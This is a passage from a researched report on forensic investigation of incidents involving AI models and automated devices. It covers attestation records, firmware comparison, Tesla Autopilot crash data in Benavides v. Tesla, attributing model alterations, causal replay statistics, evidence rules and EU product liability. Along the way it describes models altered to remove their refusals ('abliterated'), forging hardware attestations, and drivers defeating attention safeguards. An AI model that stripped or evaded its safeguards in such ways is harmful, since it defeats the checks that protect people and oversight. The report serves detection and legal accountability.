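Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field still lacks model version attestation, which they define as a "verifiable and timestamped binding" between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. An investigator in an ordinary computer case can return to a preserved disk, but an outsider examining a hosted model has to assume, without verification, that it is the same model that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules point towards such attestation, but the Act does not define it.

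The prototypes suggest that adoption is a bigger obstacle than the technique itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but that neither offers protected execution through the services customers use to query hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such option. The paper rates the technology as ready enough for providers to comply if a regulator required it within two or three years. For now, someone investigating an incident involving a major hosted model should expect to find a version name in a log but no signed record to confirm it.

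### Valid, failed and missing records

A valid record shows what the machine loaded but not whether it was safe. The chip will sign the hash of a model even if its refusals have been removed. If the model that caused the harm matched its reference value, the record counts against the claim that the user altered the weights, but it does not establish whether the system failed as supplied.

An attestation record also does not show that the inputs were genuine. If a user gives an agent a forged invoice, or a camera sends it a false picture, the record will contain the correct hash of the false input.

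A failed check can also have an innocent explanation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on whether the list of reference values is up to date. If the developer released an update and forgot to add it to the list, every properly updated machine would fail the check.

Missing attestation records are currently almost no evidence of tampering, because few systems make them. Suppose that 95% of unaltered systems and all altered systems lack them. The likelihood ratio for a missing record is then 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. A gap in a regular series of records matters more. If a machine produced a signed record every hour for a year and stopped for the three hours around the incident, the user should have to explain why, although a power cut or a crash could be the cause.

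### When the user owns the machine

In 2025, researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to the hardware forge attestations. The manufacturers replied that they don't promise to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on physical attacks unchanged.

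Both companies act on some of these reports. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released fixes in December 2025 for a separate problem that required physical access, although it considered that one out of scope too. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 so that verifiers would reject forgeries the researchers had made with a genuine key, but a verifier using an old copy of the list would still accept them. Software is also a weak point, since Tom's Hardware reports a later flaw that could let a dishonest host forge AMD's attestation reports.

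The manufacturers' position makes more sense for cloud computing, where the customer mainly worries about the host's software and other tenants, than for a dispute over alteration, where the person with physical access may be the suspect. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that, in attestation generally, a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

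A valid record's strength as evidence therefore depends on who could open the machine and who benefits from the record. If the user rented the server from a cloud company with no stake in the outcome, the user would usually have needed that company's help or a software flaw to forge the record. If the user owned the server, a record that clears the user is weaker, particularly when the user is a company that faces a large claim and has the money and skill for such an attack. Records that favour a developer are also weaker if they come from its own data centre. A record that counts against the machine's owner keeps most of its strength, because owners have little reason to forge evidence against themselves.

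Someone who extracts a signing key after an accident can make a record with any content and any date, but can't insert it into a public log as it stood before the accident. The investigator should therefore look for copies that left the machine at the time, and check the signing key against the manufacturer's current revocation list. A revoked key doesn't prove that an old record is false, because the key may have been sound when the chip signed it. The record may still be usable if a copy was stored outside the machine before the key leaked, but without such a copy the investigator can't tell the record from a later forgery.

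## Device firmware and manual overrides

The owner of a car, drone or robot has physical access to it and can reprogram it, trick its sensors, or use the manual controls the developer provided to take over. Comparing the device's software with the reference copy can reveal reprogramming, but to detect a tricked sensor or a foot on the accelerator, the investigator also needs whatever the device recorded about its sensors and controls.

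### Reading and comparing firmware

Most devices keep their firmware in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. An examiner typically works in this order:

1. Ask the device for its version numbers and checksums through the diagnostic port. This takes minutes, but the device's own software supplies the answers, and altered firmware can supply false ones.
2. Copy the memory without starting the device, either through a debugging connector on the circuit board or by removing the chip and reading it separately.
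3. Split the copy into its parts: the start-up program, the operating system, any AI model, the settings, and data unique to that unit.
4. Hash each part and compare it with the reference copy for the same version and hardware.
5. Where a part differs, compare individual files and instructions to find out what the difference does.

The third step matters because a hash of the whole chip almost never matches, since serial numbers, sensor calibration and logs differ even between two untouched units. The settings still need a close look, because a single number may set a speed limit or a braking threshold. Many devices also keep a second copy of the system in case an update fails, and that copy may be the version from before the last update. Encryption can make everything copied from the chip unreadable without the keys, which the manufacturer usually holds.

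Some devices make part of this work unnecessary. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, writes a log for each flight with the firmware version, the settings, the pilot's stick movements and every change of flight mode. The log shows whether the user raised a limit before take-off or took manual control in flight. Robot arms from Universal Robots display a short checksum of their safety settings. If it differs from the checksum on the installation paperwork, someone has changed those settings since installation.

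### What remains after someone restores the original

If a user reinstalls the original firmware before the inspection, the device will pass the comparison, so the examiner also checks protections and counters that reinstallation doesn't reset.

With **secure boot**, each program in the startup sequence checks the developer's signature on the next one and starts it only if the signature is valid. Measured boot, the basis of attestation, records the next program's hash and starts it regardless. If secure boot was on and had no known flaw, altered firmware probably never ran. If it was off, someone could have run altered firmware, but the setting alone doesn't show that anyone did.

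A **tamper fuse** is a link in a chip that the device can burn once and nobody can repair. Samsung's Galaxy phones have one called the warranty bit. It reads 0x0 on a new phone and changes to 0x1 when the phone first starts with a core system component that Samsung has not approved. Reinstalling Samsung's firmware restores the original software, but the bit stays at 0x1 and features such as Samsung Pay remain blocked. The fuse doesn't show what the unapproved software was, when it ran or who owned the phone then. A replacement circuit board has an unburned fuse, so the examiner should also check the board's serial number.

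A **write counter** records how many times someone has reprogrammed a unit. Suppose a car's braking controller has a count of five, but the manufacturer's service records list only three updates. The two extra writes could be an alteration and a later restoration, or a workshop repeating a failed update. Some controllers also store the date of the last write and the serial number of the tool used. A counter in ordinary memory is less reliable than a fuse because software can reset it. Older Galaxy phones stored their count of unofficial installations in ordinary memory, and a hobbyist's app called Triangle Away could set it back to zero.

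The **software identification number** comes from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which governs vehicle software updates. According to the software company itemis, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all newly sold vehicles since July 2024 in the countries that apply it. The United States does not apply it. The manufacturer assigns a number to the software relevant to each approval, such as the one for steering, so some cars need several, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes. According to slides by Intecs Solutions (2021), the car must protect these numbers, and an examiner must be able to read them from the vehicle. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions covered by each number.

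The number is a label, and a user who alters the steering software will normally leave it unchanged. It is therefore more useful for finding the right reference copy than for detecting an alteration.

| Trace | Shows that a change occurred? | Shows what changed? | Shows when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the reference copy | Yes, unless the user restored the original | Yes | Rarely |
| Secure boot status | No, only whether altered firmware could run | No | No |
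| Tamper fuse | Yes, even after restoration | No | No |
| Write counter | Yes, but official updates also count | No | Sometimes, for the last write |
| Software identification number | Only if the number itself changed | Which approved version the car should have | No |

### Tricking a safeguard from outside

A driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver has to check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla's 2019 cars did this by sensing force on the steering wheel, but a weight attached to the rim can fool this check by producing a similar force. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the seller of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Other devices plug into the car's internal network and send imitation steering signals.

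None of these devices changes the firmware, so the fuse and the counters stay as they were, and the car's log may show hands on the wheel for the whole journey. The best evidence is often the weight itself, a purchase record or a passenger's account. Detailed logs can help if they include the measured force, because a person's hands push one way and then the other while a hanging weight pulls fairly steadily. A long, steady reading is only a lead unless someone has measured how often ordinary drivers produce one, and images from a cabin camera are better evidence.

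A manual override differs from a user's change to the firmware because the developer built it in. Drivers need to be able to accelerate out of danger or brake when the system doesn't, so using the pedals is neither tampering nor, by itself, misuse.

### What crash recorders capture

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, usually in the airbag controller. Under the long-standing US rules, it stores the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. It also stores the change in speed during the impact, seat-belt use and airbag timing. A rule adopted in December 2024 extends the pre-crash recording to 20 seconds, at ten readings a second, for later models. The US rules do not require the recorder to store the date or whether driver assistance was on, but they do require it to store how many times the ignition had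 been switched on.

Even this limited record can correct a false story about tampering. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas in 2021, some people claimed that nobody had been in the driver's seat, which would have suggested that someone had tricked the car's safeguards. thevergetoday.pages.dev (2021) reports that federal investigators repaired the fire-damaged recorder with help from its manufacturer. The data indicated that both front seats were occupied, both belts were buckled, and the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%.

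Cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision need a different record. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It logs each time the system switches on or off, with the date, the time to the second and the reason, such as use of a button, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. It also logs requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. The software version at the time of each event must be identifiable. The system is expected to hold 2,500 entries, meant to cover about six months of use. Investigators can use this log to tell whether a driver overrode the system or the system gave up control, but it contains no video or continuous record of speed.

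The requirement doesn't cover systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which leave the driver responsible at all times. The fullest record for those systems is usually one the manufacturer designed for its own use.

| Evidence | Altered firmware | Safeguard tricked from outside | Ordinary override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware comparison | Shows the change, unless the user undid it | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
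| Event data recorder | Shows nothing directly | May contradict claims about who was in which seat | Shows pedal use in the last seconds |
| Automated-driving data store | Identifies the official version | May contain the false "driver present" signal | Shows the time and type of override |
| Manufacturer's detailed logs | May include software versions | May include steering force and cabin images | Can show pedal use, warnings and which functions stayed on |

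A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows what such data can establish. A Tesla ran off the end of a residential street and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), largely support his account, but they also show that after engaging the system he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Because a driver can override a system while it is on, investigators have to ask which functions the driver overrode and for how long.

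### The crash on Card Sound Road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury held the company partly responsible even though nobody seriously disputed the override. Most of the facts below come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which lists what the two sides agreed on.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. He never pressed the pedal past 20%, and at that level Autopilot stayed engaged and kept steering. About 66 seconds before the impact, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

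McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with no recorded cause. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

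A report that Autopilot was "off at impact" would have been accurate but misleading. Five seconds of event-recorder data would have included McGee's pedal inputs and speed, but not the message a minute earlier or the start of the override. The two sides had far more data than that and still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

Tesla's records from before the crash also included 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months that McGee had owned the car. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. This defeated the safeguard without a weight, a gadget or a software change. Tesla had recorded the misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

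### The collision data

According to Electrek (2025), within about three minutes of the crash, the car had combined its camera video, internal network data and event-recorder data into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was normal practice.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that a technician worked on the central screen's computer and told the investigator the data was corrupted. The snapshot was in the other one, the Autopilot computer. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew his testimony because other evidence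 contradicted it. Switching that computer on risked starting an update and overwriting data marked for deletion.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its servers by two identification numbers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol.

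Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected and instead worked from a forensic copy of its memory. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it just after the crash, five and a half years earlier. He used the data to make a video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds.

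Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said it would never have hidden the snapshot, because the video showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought Tesla had hidden the data deliberately, and a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld or destroyed anything on purpose. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting costs, but refused to punish the company by deciding the case against it.

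Whether or not anyone meant to hide the data, the developer had received it within minutes, and the injured people got it only because the police had kept a damaged computer. In the Katy case, by contrast, Tesla released information about the driver's override four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy. An investigator who relies on the developer will therefore get the evidence when the developer finds it and chooses to share it. It is safer to secure the device early, keep it switched off and copy its memory before anyone tests it. Investigators should also ask the developer for upload receipts and deletion logs as well as the data. These steps may not be enough in future, because Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the same data from a new crash.

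### The verdict and Tesla's case

Before the trial, Judge Bloom dismissed the claim that this car had a manufacturing defect but let the claims about its design and warnings proceed. She wrote that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Proving that the car's firmware exactly matched the reference version would not have helped Tesla with these claims, because the plaintiffs were objecting to the design itself.

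The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention by their hands on the wheel instead of with a camera, and limited automatic braking to obstacles in the car's own lane. They also alleged that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. They argued that the system had made McGee complacent, and that the pedal data could not disprove this.

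On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the judgment against Tesla to $243 million.

In a motion four weeks later, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he was speeding in the dark and looking for a phone with his foot on the accelerator. He had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. He had never read the owner's manual, and he had ignored repeated warnings that night. Tesla tested the leading 2019 models and found none that could have avoided the collision. It also argued that punishing a company for adding safety features that a reckless driver overrides would discourage such features.

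Parts of this argument are strong. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and that disabling it would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. McGee also had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. Other evidence helps both sides. Tesla argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. But he was searching for his phone at the time, which supports the complaint that hands on a wheel are a poor measure of attention.

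Tesla also objected that the dispute over the snapshot had turned the jury against it. The judge had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, yet the plaintiffs' lawyers could still present it as a sign of guilt. Nobody knows how much this affected the verdict, so the 33% is not a reliable measure of how much the jury blamed the design.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected the missing features, and that braking for objects outside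 the lane could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there.

Others focus on the $200 million in punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses, which would be just under $130 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly law centre, argues for no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to Tesla's share.

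The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the latest entry on its page about the case is from 9 July. Reducing the punitive damages would not change the finding of shared fault. If the court instead accepts that McGee was the sole cause, proof of an override would become a much stronger defence for developers in Florida. Under the current judgment, McGee, who overrode the system and admitted fault, bears two-thirds of the blame and the developer bears the rest.

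## Who made the change, and whether it caused the harm

In the Florida crash, nobody disputed who was pressing the accelerator, but it is less obvious who rewrote a settings file or altered a model. The investigator usually finds the change on a machine, then has to connect it to an account and the account to a person. Even if the investigator identifies that person, the harm might have happened without the change.

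### From a changed file to a person

Suppose a model file on an office server changed at 14:05 on a Tuesday. The investigator can start with everyone who could have changed it and narrow the list:

1. List every account that had permission to change the file, including administrators, update programs and the agent itself.
2. Check which of these accounts were active at 14:05, and from which devices and network addresses.
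3. Look at what they did just before and after, such as downloading a model or starting a training run.
4. Use evidence from outside the server, such as door records or messages to colleagues, to establish who was using the account.

The last step is often the hardest, because several people may know the same password.

Programs that run models locally leave some traces that help identify who used them. On Linux, Ollama's installer creates a system account called "ollama" and a model folder for the whole machine, so a model file's listed owner may be that account rather than a person. The history of typed prompts is in each user's own folder, which helps distinguish people who share a computer but log in separately. Murtuza found that LM Studio's server logs record the network addresses of other devices that send it requests, so the person who used the model may never have touched the computer.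 Requests from scripts appear in a separate store, not in the chat history. Saved credentials can link the program to an online account. Murtuza did not examine shared servers or cloud machines, where it is likely to be harder to tell who made a change.

File times are easy to misread. On Windows, copying a file normally gives the copy a new creation time but keeps the old modification time. A model copied from a USB stick on Tuesday may show Tuesday as its creation date and a day in March as its modification date, and neither date shows when anyone first ran it. A user who controls the computer can also set its clock back or change the file times directly. The investigator should compare the file times with records the user doesn't control, such as an off-site backup or a hosting company's download log.

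If the file matches a published altered model, the upload date is the earliest the user could have downloaded it from that page. LM Studio can keep a model's descriptive files after the user deletes the weights, so the folder may show that the user once had an uncensored model. A folder name containing "abliterated" suggests that the user knew the model had been altered, but if the name was neutral, they may have believed it was an ordinary copy.

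A user may also say that an intruder took over the account. A login from an unfamiliar place, malware, or an unexplained access key would support this. Their absence is weaker evidence against it, because a colleague using the same computer would leave none of these signs.

*Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) describes someone who reprograms a delivery drone to drop its load on a person and then resets it to disguise the attack. If a reset came after the incident but before the inspection, the investigator should ask who had access and already knew about the incident. An intruder might want to hide the change as much as the owner would.

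### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that a test detects 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones. These figures are illustrative. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 5, or 18. The probability that a flagged model is altered also depends on the prior, which is how probable alteration was before the test:

| Among 1,000 models | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
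|---|---|---|
| Altered | 100 | 500 |
| Altered and flagged | 90 | 450 |
| Unaltered but flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Share of flagged models that are altered | 67% | 95% |
| Share of unflagged models that are altered | 1% | 10% |

The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

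The 5% false positive rate is the share of unaltered models that the test flags, not the chance that the user is innocent. With the lower prior, a third of the flagged models are unaltered. The 67% is the chance that a flagged model was altered, not that the user altered it, since a third party could have done so.

The prior should be based on systems that have been in this kind of incident, because alteration may be more common among them than among systems in general. Good figures for this rate probably don't exist. An expert can avoid choosing a prior by reporting the likelihood ratio and showing what it implies for several priors. The court can then judge the prior from the other evidence.

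### Combining tests

If a second test had the same error rates, also flagged the model, and were independent of the first, the two likelihood ratios would multiply to 324 and raise a prior of 10% to 97%. But tests of the same weights often make the same mistakes. For example, two measures of how concentrated a weight change is may both react to harmless LoRA fine-tuning.

In the column with the 10% prior, the first test wrongly flagged 45 models. An independent second test would flag only about two of them. But if both tests react to LoRA, the second might flag 40 of the 45, along with 85 of the 90 altered models that the first test caught. Of the 125 models flagged twice, 85 (68%) would be altered, barely more than the 67% after the first test alone.

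The expert should run both tests on the same set of known models and count how often they are both wrong about the same model. Without that count, the expert should report the stronger result and describe the other as consistent with it. A file comparison and a building's door records are more likely than these two tests to fail for different reasons, but even they can share a weakness if one person controls both.

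### Replaying the incident

To find out whether the change caused the harm, an investigator can run the incident again with and without it:

1. Rebuild what the system received, including its instructions, memory and retrieved documents.
2. Define what counts as harm before the first run.
3. Run the reference version and the altered version many times each with the original settings, using simulated tools so that no real payment or e-mail goes out.
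4. Have someone who doesn't know which version produced each result count the harmful ones.

Many runs are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input. If harm follows in 2% of the reference runs and 30% of the altered runs, then

probability that the change was necessary = (30 − 2) / 30 = 93%.

The reference system would account for about two of every 30 harmful runs of the altered system. If the altered system causes harm in 30% of runs and the reference system in 20%, the share of harmful runs attributable to the alteration is (30 − 20) / 30, or 33%.

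*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the change, given that both occurred. It shows that the formula gives exactly this probability only under the assumptions of exogeneity and monotonicity.

Exogeneity means that no other factor distorts the comparison between altered and unaltered systems. A comparison based on accident statistics would often fail this condition, since people who remove a model's refusals probably also make more dangerous requests. A replay avoids this problem because the investigator chooses which version to run and gives both versions the same input.

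However, the change may have produced the input. Suppose an altered agent wrote a reckless plan on Monday and carried it out on Wednesday. A replay that starts on Wednesday gives the reference version the same plan, so the two versions may look equally dangerous. The replay should start before the change could have had any effect. The reference version may then take a different path and make tool calls that have no logged response, so the investigator has to simulate the responses and explain how.

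Monotonicity is the assumption that the change never prevents harm the original would have caused. It can be false, because a model without refusals might help with a dangerous request but also give urgent medical advice that the original would have withheld. If the assumption fails, 93% and 33% are minimums. In the second example, the altered version's 30 harmful runs in every 100 might include all 20 in which the original would also have caused harm, which leaves 10 due to the change. Or the change might have prevented those 20 and caused 30 different ones. The probability of necessity could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

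In cases about drugs and toxic substances, courts have used the rule of thumb that if exposure more than doubles the risk, it was more likely than not the cause, because the formula then gives more than 50%. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013) point out in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* that when the risk less than doubles, as it does from 20% to 30%, the change could still have been more likely than not the cause.

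### Few runs and missing context

Random variation adds to this uncertainty. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the formula's result:

| Harmful reference runs | Harmful altered runs | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 93% | 73–98% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 93% | 90–96% |
| 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 33% | 0–59% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 33% | 22–43% |

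Ten runs are rarely enough. A reference system that causes no harm in ten runs might still have a true rate of about 26%.

More runs don't correct an error in the reconstruction. Suppose the logs are missing a document the agent read, and there are two plausible versions of it. The reference system causes harm in 2% of runs with one version and 15% with the other. If the altered system causes harm in 30% of runs with either version, the estimated probability that the alteration caused the harm is 93% or 50%, and the investigator should report both. Finding the document would settle which estimate applies. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows more generally that measuring additional circumstances can narrow the range in which the probability must lie.

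Dawid and colleagues argue that the choice of comparison is partly a matter of policy. Their example is lawsuits over the health costs of smoking, in which tobacco companies could argue that smokers save public money by dying early. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence and compared the actual costs with those of people who live just as long but in better health. In a dispute over alteration, the comparison might be with the system as released, with the version the developer would have installed by the date of the incident, or with the user's licensed fine-tune minus one forbidden edit. The parties should agree on the comparison before the replay, since each may give a different answer.

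When there are several changes, the investigator should test them separately and together. Suppose harm occurs in 2% of runs of the original system, 4% with only the user's edit to the weights, 3% with only the developer's update to the instructions, and 30% with both. Without the user's edit, the rate falls from 30% to 3%, so the edit's probability of necessity is 90%. For the developer's update, it is 87%. These numbers add up to more than 100% because the harm usually needed both changes, so they can't be used as shares of the blame.

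The replay also assumes that the alteration was present. If that is uncertain, Dawid and colleagues multiply the probability of causation by the probability of exposure. Here, exposure means alteration, and its probability is based on everything known, including the harm. The illustrative figures are 67% for alteration and 93% for necessity, and we can assume an 80% chance that this user made any alteration there was. The probability that the user altered the system and thereby caused the harm is then 0.67 × 0.80 × 0.93, or about 50%, although each step looked fairly convincing by itself. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps are true, and the replay figure may be only a minimum. Whether a court combines the steps in this way or judges each separately is a legal question.

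### Reporting confidence

An expert should give separate conclusions about which system ran, how it differed, who changed it and what the change caused. The sentence "There is a 95% chance that the user altered the model" depends on an unstated prior and mixes two of these questions. Using the illustrative figures, it would be better to write, "This result is about 18 times more probable if someone altered the model than if nobody did." The expert should also state how many models that figure is based on, whether they resemble the one in dispute, and which other explanations the test can't exclude. The report should include the tests that found nothing.

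Labels such as "high confidence" mean little unless the expert defines them. An expert who gives personal odds, as Shambaugh did for the MJ Rathbun post, should present them as a judgement.

### What courts ask of the methods

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in United States federal courts. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the text because many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. The *Daubert* factors include whether the method has a known error rate, whether others can test it, whether it has passed peer review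 and whether specialists accept it.

A sound method can still fail the requirement of reliable application. An audit validated on ordinary fine-tunes of small chat models may be unreliable for a large reasoning model. The methods differ widely in how much anyone knows about their errors:

| Method | Measured errors | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison | Practically none | Does not show what a change did |
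| Ancestry from weights (modelDNA, AWM) | No false matches in 107 and 90 unrelated pairs | The true rate could still be about 3% |
| Audit for removed refusals (Hurtado) | Missed 10% and wrongly flagged 11% | Only 37 harmless models |
| Fingerprints from answers (LeafBench) | Missed 64–77% of descendants at a 1% false positive rate | Does not separate altered from unaltered descendants |
| Tracing injected instructions (AgentTracer) | Found the exact entry point in 94% of cases | No test on harm that the user had ordered |
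| Attribution from local files and agent logs (Murtuza; Gruber and Hilgert) | No error rate | No trials with a known culprit |
| Replay | Random variation is calculable | Errors in the reconstruction are not |

The ancestry tests and the refusal audit come closest to realistic cases, because they used models that people had published for their own reasons. But none of these figures comes from real incidents with known causes. The evidence is weakest on who made the change, which is often what the parties care about most. An expert can explain what a login record or file timestamp shows, but has no measurement of how often such evidence points to the wrong person.

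Courts also need proof that a digital record is what a party says it is. A qualified person can supply this proof in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) allows this for records that an electronic system generates, such as an agent's log, and Rule 902(14) allows it for copies of data, which the certifier normally verifies by hash. Neither certificate proves that the contents are true, and the committee's note to Rule 902(13) expressly allows the opposing party to object that the information is unreliable.

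### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but it may not cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. A company might, for example, submit a language model's summary of an agent's logs as proof that the user gave the order. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence. After mixed public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May 2026 not to advance it. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

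The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. The draft's explanatory note is still a useful checklist for forensic tools. Judges following it would ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, which records it keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output.

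An ordinary witness, such as an agent's owner, might also testify that the agent "told" them a colleague had changed its instructions. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents such testimony. He would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI.

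The committee is also drafting a rule for evidence that a party may have fabricated with generative AI, which could include a forged conversation log. The challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has suggested a list of warning signs, including anomalous metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody.

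## What the findings mean for legal responsibility

A court can accept every technical finding against a user and still hold the developer liable. Product liability depends on whether the product was unsafe, and a product whose safeguards are too easy to remove may have been unsafe when the developer supplied it. Legal rules also determine which side loses when nobody can prove what happened.

### The European Union's new rules

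The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. Its recitals, which explain the articles and guide courts in reading them, confirm that software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, pre-publication text). A model released in 2025 stays under the old rules unless a later update substantially modifies it, making it a new product.

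Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. A client who loses savings because an assistant recommended a fraudulent investment has suffered a purely financial loss and would have to sue under other law.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. This defence fails if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and it includes changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". The developer of a hosted model therefore stays in control while the model is hosted.

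Downloaded weights are harder to classify. The developer can publish a new version but can't update the file on a user's disk. Many licences also allow fine-tuning, and the directive doesn't settle whether such a licence is consent to whatever the user did. An injured person could argue that it is. The developer could reply that, under recital 18, merely making it technically possible to connect other components is not consent, and that the same should hold for fine-tuning.

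### When a user becomes the manufacturer

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Product safety law determines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the directive has its own test with two parts:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
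2. The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of an existing one or raises the level of risk.
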